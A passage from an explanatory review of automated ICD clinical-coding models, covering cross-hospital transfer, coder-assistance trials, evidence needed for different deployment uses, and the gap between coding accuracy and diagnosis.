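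Even within the Boston hospital, performance varies widely with the type of document. Motzfeldt and colleagues trained PLM-ICD on MIMIC-IV and tested it on the different kinds of notes in *MDACE*. Its micro F1 was 55% on discharge summaries, 41% on physicians' notes and 15% on radiology reports.

### Moving a model to another hospital

None of the studies discussed here measures the F1 of a MIMIC-III model on the full set of codes for inpatients at another hospital. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) comes closest. It trained models on MIMIC-III to predict diagnoses from the information available at admission, then applied them without retraining to 1,118 notes from i2b2, a separate collection of clinical text.

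The models' macro AUC-ROC was about as high as on MIMIC-III, which the researchers took as evidence that the models generalise to other hospitals. This evidence is limited because each note had at most five possible codes and AUC-ROC can be high even when many predictions are wrong.

Results were much worse on outpatient notes. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* reports that PLM-ICD, which was trained on inpatient notes, had an F1 of 24.8% on 120 outpatient notes. F1 rose to 35.0% when codes only had to match one level up in the ICD-10 hierarchy, so some of the wrong codes were close to the correct ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024 with no training on hospital codes, scored 43.0% with a one-line prompt. A general model can therefore outperform a specialist model outside the setting the specialist model was trained for.

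The clearest measurement of how well coding models transfer between hospitals comes from Taiwan. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM...*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several models on about 100,000 discharge summaries from a medical centre in Kaohsiung. They tested the models on other summaries from the same period, summaries from the same hospital in late 2024, and summaries from a hospital in Taitung, without retraining for the later tests. The models included BioMistral and Llama 2, language models with 7 billion parameters that write out the codes.

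| Model | F1, same hospital and period | F1, same hospital, late 2024 | F1, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GRU | 57.1 | 50.1 | 18.4 |
| Standard BERT | 46.6 | 42.1 | 11.5 |
| PLM-ICD | 67.8 | – | 57.3 |
| Llama 2 | 74.9 | 72.3 | 60.5 |
| BioMistral | 78.0 | 75.4 | 62.0 |

(The table omits PLM-ICD's score for late 2024 because it doesn't agree with the precision and recall printed beside it.)

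BioMistral lost 2.6 points over three years at the same hospital and 16 points in the move to the second hospital. The first loss may be underestimated, because many coders in late 2024 had seen suggestions from one of the models before they chose their codes. PLM-ICD lost 10.5 points at the second hospital, less than either of the large language models. Dai and colleagues nevertheless describe the large language models as the most robust, and those models kept the highest scores.

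Both hospitals use the same coding system and the same standard for structuring documents, so performance would probably drop more if a model were moved to another country. Doctors in Kaohsiung usually put the diagnoses that need codes in one section, while those in Taitung spread them through the summary. The training data also lacked some codes, such as the one for a past COVID-19 infection. A hospital considering a model from elsewhere should therefore test it on a sample of its own notes first.

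A model can score well overall on local data and still do poorly on difficult cases. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* (Malycha, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model trained on 500,000 local episodes of care. Its F1 was 71% on all 50,000 test episodes but 57.9% without dialysis visits, which are frequent and presumably easy to code. The lower figure is close to PLM-ICD's scores on MIMIC. The model got the primary diagnosis exactly right in only 52% of episodes. Hospital staff are still validating the system and do not yet use it for routine coding. All but one of the researchers own shares in the company that helped to develop it.

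### Coders working with software suggestions

A model that is too inaccurate to work alone may still help a coder. Three studies have tested this, with mixed results.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, asked eight coders at a Taiwanese hospital to code some records unaided and others with a model's suggestions. The coders' median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922 with the suggestions, while their median time stayed at about 5 minutes 40 seconds per case. Two of the eight did slightly worse with the suggestions. The model had been trained on another hospital's records, so suggestions can be useful even at a hospital that didn't supply the training data. However, the coders worked unaided first and then used the suggestions on different cases, so practice or easier cases may explain part of the gain.

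*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), a study in Norway and Sweden, found a gain in speed instead. Fifteen participants each coded ten longer and ten shorter Swedish notes, using a tool that suggests five to seven codes for digestive diseases. The tool reduced the median time on longer notes by 123 seconds, or 46%, but did not significantly change the time on shorter ones. Accuracy was 67% with the tool and 62% without it on longer notes, and 70% and 60% on shorter ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

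Differences between the groups may explain part of the time saving. Six of the nine participants who coded the longer notes unaided were Norwegian, while five of the six others who coded the same notes with the tool were Swedish. Reading notes in their own language may have made the second group faster. Even the longer notes averaged only 307 words, about a fifth of the length of a MIMIC-III summary.

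The largest trial took place during routine work at the Kaohsiung hospital in late 2024. Dai and colleagues assigned ten coders to different workflows from week to week, one manual and three that each offered suggestions from a different model. Across 10,688 summaries, coders worked significantly faster with each of the three models than without one.

However, the time savings did not track the models' accuracy. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, although its F1 during the trial was 52.8% and BioMistral's was 75.4%. An older model with an F1 of 22.2% also saved time. If the coders were faster because they could accept correct suggestions, the best model should have helped most. They may instead have become faster as they got used to the system. The share of summaries coded with AI rose from 37% in October to 91% in December, so the manual cases came disproportionately from the early weeks.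 Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the week. They conclude that accuracy did not fall, but their main results don't compare the coders' accuracy with and without AI.

The main results of the three studies do not show how often coders accepted a wrong suggestion or overlooked a code the software had missed. Hospitals need to know both, because faster coding is no benefit if it comes from less careful checking.

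### Four uses and the evidence each one needs

| Use | What a hospital should measure |
|---|---|
| Suggesting codes to a coder | The coder's time and errors with and without the software |
| Auditing finished coding | The share of alerts that a reviewer upholds, and the faults that the software misses |
| Coding selected cases unaided | The error rate among the cases that the software selects |
| Full automation | Errors on all cases, including rare codes, the order of codes and the resulting payment |

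When software suggests codes to a human coder, recall matters more than exact match, because the coder can reject a wrong code. Gan and colleagues recommend measuring recall within a short list of suggested codes and testing the software with its users, who may trust it too much or too little. They also suggest that the software could offer only the broader category and let the coder choose the detailed code.

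An auditing tool works after the coder has finished, so it must raise few false alarms. Gan and colleagues give the example of a model whose top-ranked code is right 95% of the time. If the coder's list lacks that code, the case deserves a second look. Probably fewer than 95% of these alerts would be correct, because they arise only where the model and the coder disagree. In the Danish checks, which used deliberately low thresholds, about three-quarters or more of the alerts proved correct. A fair audit must also look for codes that the record doesn't support, because adding missing codes without removing unsupported ones will tend to raise bills.

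The most plausible route to automation is for software to code selected cases without human review, provided it selects them well. If it picks 300 of every 1,000 cases as safe to code alone, the hospital needs to know the error rate for those 300 rather than the average for all 1,000. If reviewers check a random sample of 300 cases that the software selected and find no errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true error rate for such cases is below 1%.

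MIMIC has few obvious candidates for this, since only about 1% of MIMIC-IV stays have a single three-character diagnosis category and more than half have at least six. Gan and colleagues expect outpatient visits to be more suitable. The dialysis visits in South Australia may also be a good starting point.

Full automation needs much stronger evidence than any of these studies provides. On MIMIC, a model's full list of codes matches the recorded list about 1% of the time, which gives a hospital no basis for sending the model's codes straight to an insurer. The lists that don't match aren't necessarily useless, since some of the recorded codes are themselves doubtful.

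### Coding and diagnosis

A high score on the benchmark also doesn't show that a model can diagnose or treat patients reliably. By the time a model reads a discharge summary, the doctors have already done both. Suppose the invented pneumonia patient actually had a blood clot in her lung, which her doctors mistook for pneumonia. The coder would be right to record pneumonia, because that is what the doctors documented, and a model that predicted the same code would be scored as correct, whether or not it could have noticed the mistake.

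The procedure codes don't test treatment decisions either, because they record, for example, that a patient was on a ventilator but not whether she needed to be. The models in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* come closer to diagnosis because they predict from what was known at admission, but their predictions are still scored against the hospital's codes.

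Coding errors can still harm people indirectly. Edin and colleagues cite a rise in suicides by charcoal burning in East Asia in the early 2000s, when a lack of reliable data hindered prevention. A model that finds uncoded suicide attempts could improve such data even if it can't judge whether a particular patient is at risk. To test whether a model can judge risk, researchers would need notes written before the outcome was known and a record of what later happened to each patient.
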